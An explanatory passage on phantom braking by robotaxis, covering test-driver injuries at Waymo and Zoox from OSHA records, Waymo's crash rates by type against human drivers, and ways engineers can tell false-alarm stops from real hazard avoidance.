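Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. The update may have fixed the fault that NHTSA investigated without ending all needless stops, or later software may have brought them back. Braking rates from before and after the update would help settle this.

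Other companies have had similar trouble. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* mentions a four-year NHTSA investigation of phantom braking in Tesla's cars. It also cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who found that automated vehicles often make dangerous stops for harmless objects beside the road.

Around the end of August 2026, TechCrunch published an analysis of injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety regulator. The records list at least 24 injuries, including sprains and whiplash, to test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. 凤凰网 puts 16 of them at a contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers and up to eight at Zoox, and reports that they did not result from collisions. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* adds that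 the contractor, Transdev, reported 11 injuries in 2025, caused largely by aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after an unexplained stop.

A crash rate leaves out injuries like these because nothing hit the car. But the counts don't show whether the cars have become rougher. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* points out that injuries rose as the companies, Waymo in particular, drove more test miles. Engadget notes that OSHA's narrow reporting rules also leave the records incomplete.

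### Crashes from behind

If driverless cars often brake without warning, other drivers should run into them more often. The IIHS comparison that found 68% fewer crashes overall for Waymo's driverless cars also reports results by crash type. The table combines results from Teoh and colleagues with those in Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*.

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
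|---|---|
| Waymo car runs into the back of another vehicle | −91% |
| Single vehicle | −85% |
| Sideswipe | −77% |
| Side-on or at an angle | −61% |
| Another vehicle runs into the back of the Waymo car | −40% |

Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones. This is evidence against a large overall effect of phantom braking on crashes, at least for Waymo between 2021 and 2024. The reduction is the smallest in the table, which is unsurprising because the driver behind has most of the control over such a crash.

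The figure could still hide a smaller effect, because Waymo's cars drove mainly on slow city streets. If those streets alone would have put the crash rate 60% below the human rate, a rate only 40% below would mean that Waymo's driving had raised it by half. But if stop-and-go traffic makes such crashes more common than average, Waymo's driving lowered the rate by more than 40%.

The share of crashes in which a car is hit from behind is a poor substitute for the number of such crashes per mile. Suppose that, per million miles, human drivers are hit from behind once and have three other crashes, while a driverless car is hit from behind 0.6 times and has 0.7 other crashes. The driverless car is hit from behind less often, but those crashes make up 46% of its total, compared with 25% for human drivers, because it avoids an even larger share of the other crashes. Uber's figure of 25 out of 37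 can't show that its cars were unusually likely to be hit from behind, because it comes without mileage or a comparison with human drivers.

Legal fault doesn't establish whether a car's braking contributed to a crash. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, cite Waymo's finding that its car was stationary in 55% of the crashes in its first million driverless miles, and infer that the other driver was at fault. But a stationary car may have stopped abruptly a second earlier. They also cite an analysis of crash sequences in which a collision after the automated vehicle had stopped was a common pattern.

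Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers accounts of 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Researchers comparing two driving policies should count such crashes for both, whoever was to blame, because a policy that stops unexpectedly more often gives other drivers more chances to make a mistake.

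### What a rise in braking can mean

Data from the moments before each stop can help explain why a new policy brakes more often than the old one. The table is based on the assumption that both policies drive on similar roads in similar traffic.

| Reason for more braking | Speed before braking | Time to collision when braking starts | Real hazard ahead | Likely change in crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
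| Faster approach | Higher | Shorter | Yes | More with whatever is ahead |
| Better detection | About the same | Longer | Yes | Fewer with whatever is ahead |
| False alarms | About the same | No real conflict to measure | No | More from behind |

Two of these changes can happen together. A policy with better detection may also approach faster, so it could finish sooner with the same time to collision. That is one possible explanation for why the music-aware policy braked more in Liebman and Stone's experiment.

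Better detection can also either raise or lower the number of hard-braking events, as the Tempe crash illustrates. Uber's car recorded no hard braking before it hit and killed a pedestrian. A car that recognised her 1.2 seconds before impact and braked at once would have recorded an event. In Uber's own simulation, its revised software recognised her 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Stopping within about 80 m requires a deceleration of only 2.5 m/s², below the hard-braking threshold, so the car with the revised software would also have recorded no hard braking.

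Engineers need to examine close calls without braking as well as hard stops. They can replay each hard stop in a simulator with the braking removed. If nothing happens in the replay, the stop was probably a false alarm, although the result depends on how the simulated road users behave. They can also search the recordings for encounters in which the car did not brake and the time to collision or post-encroachment time was short.

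The gap to the vehicle behind is just as important for judging a needless stop. At 50 km/h, a following rider who reacts in one second and then brakes equally hard needs a gap of at least 13.9 m to avoid a collision. With nobody behind, the same stop causes a delay of a few seconds and may cause a sore neck.
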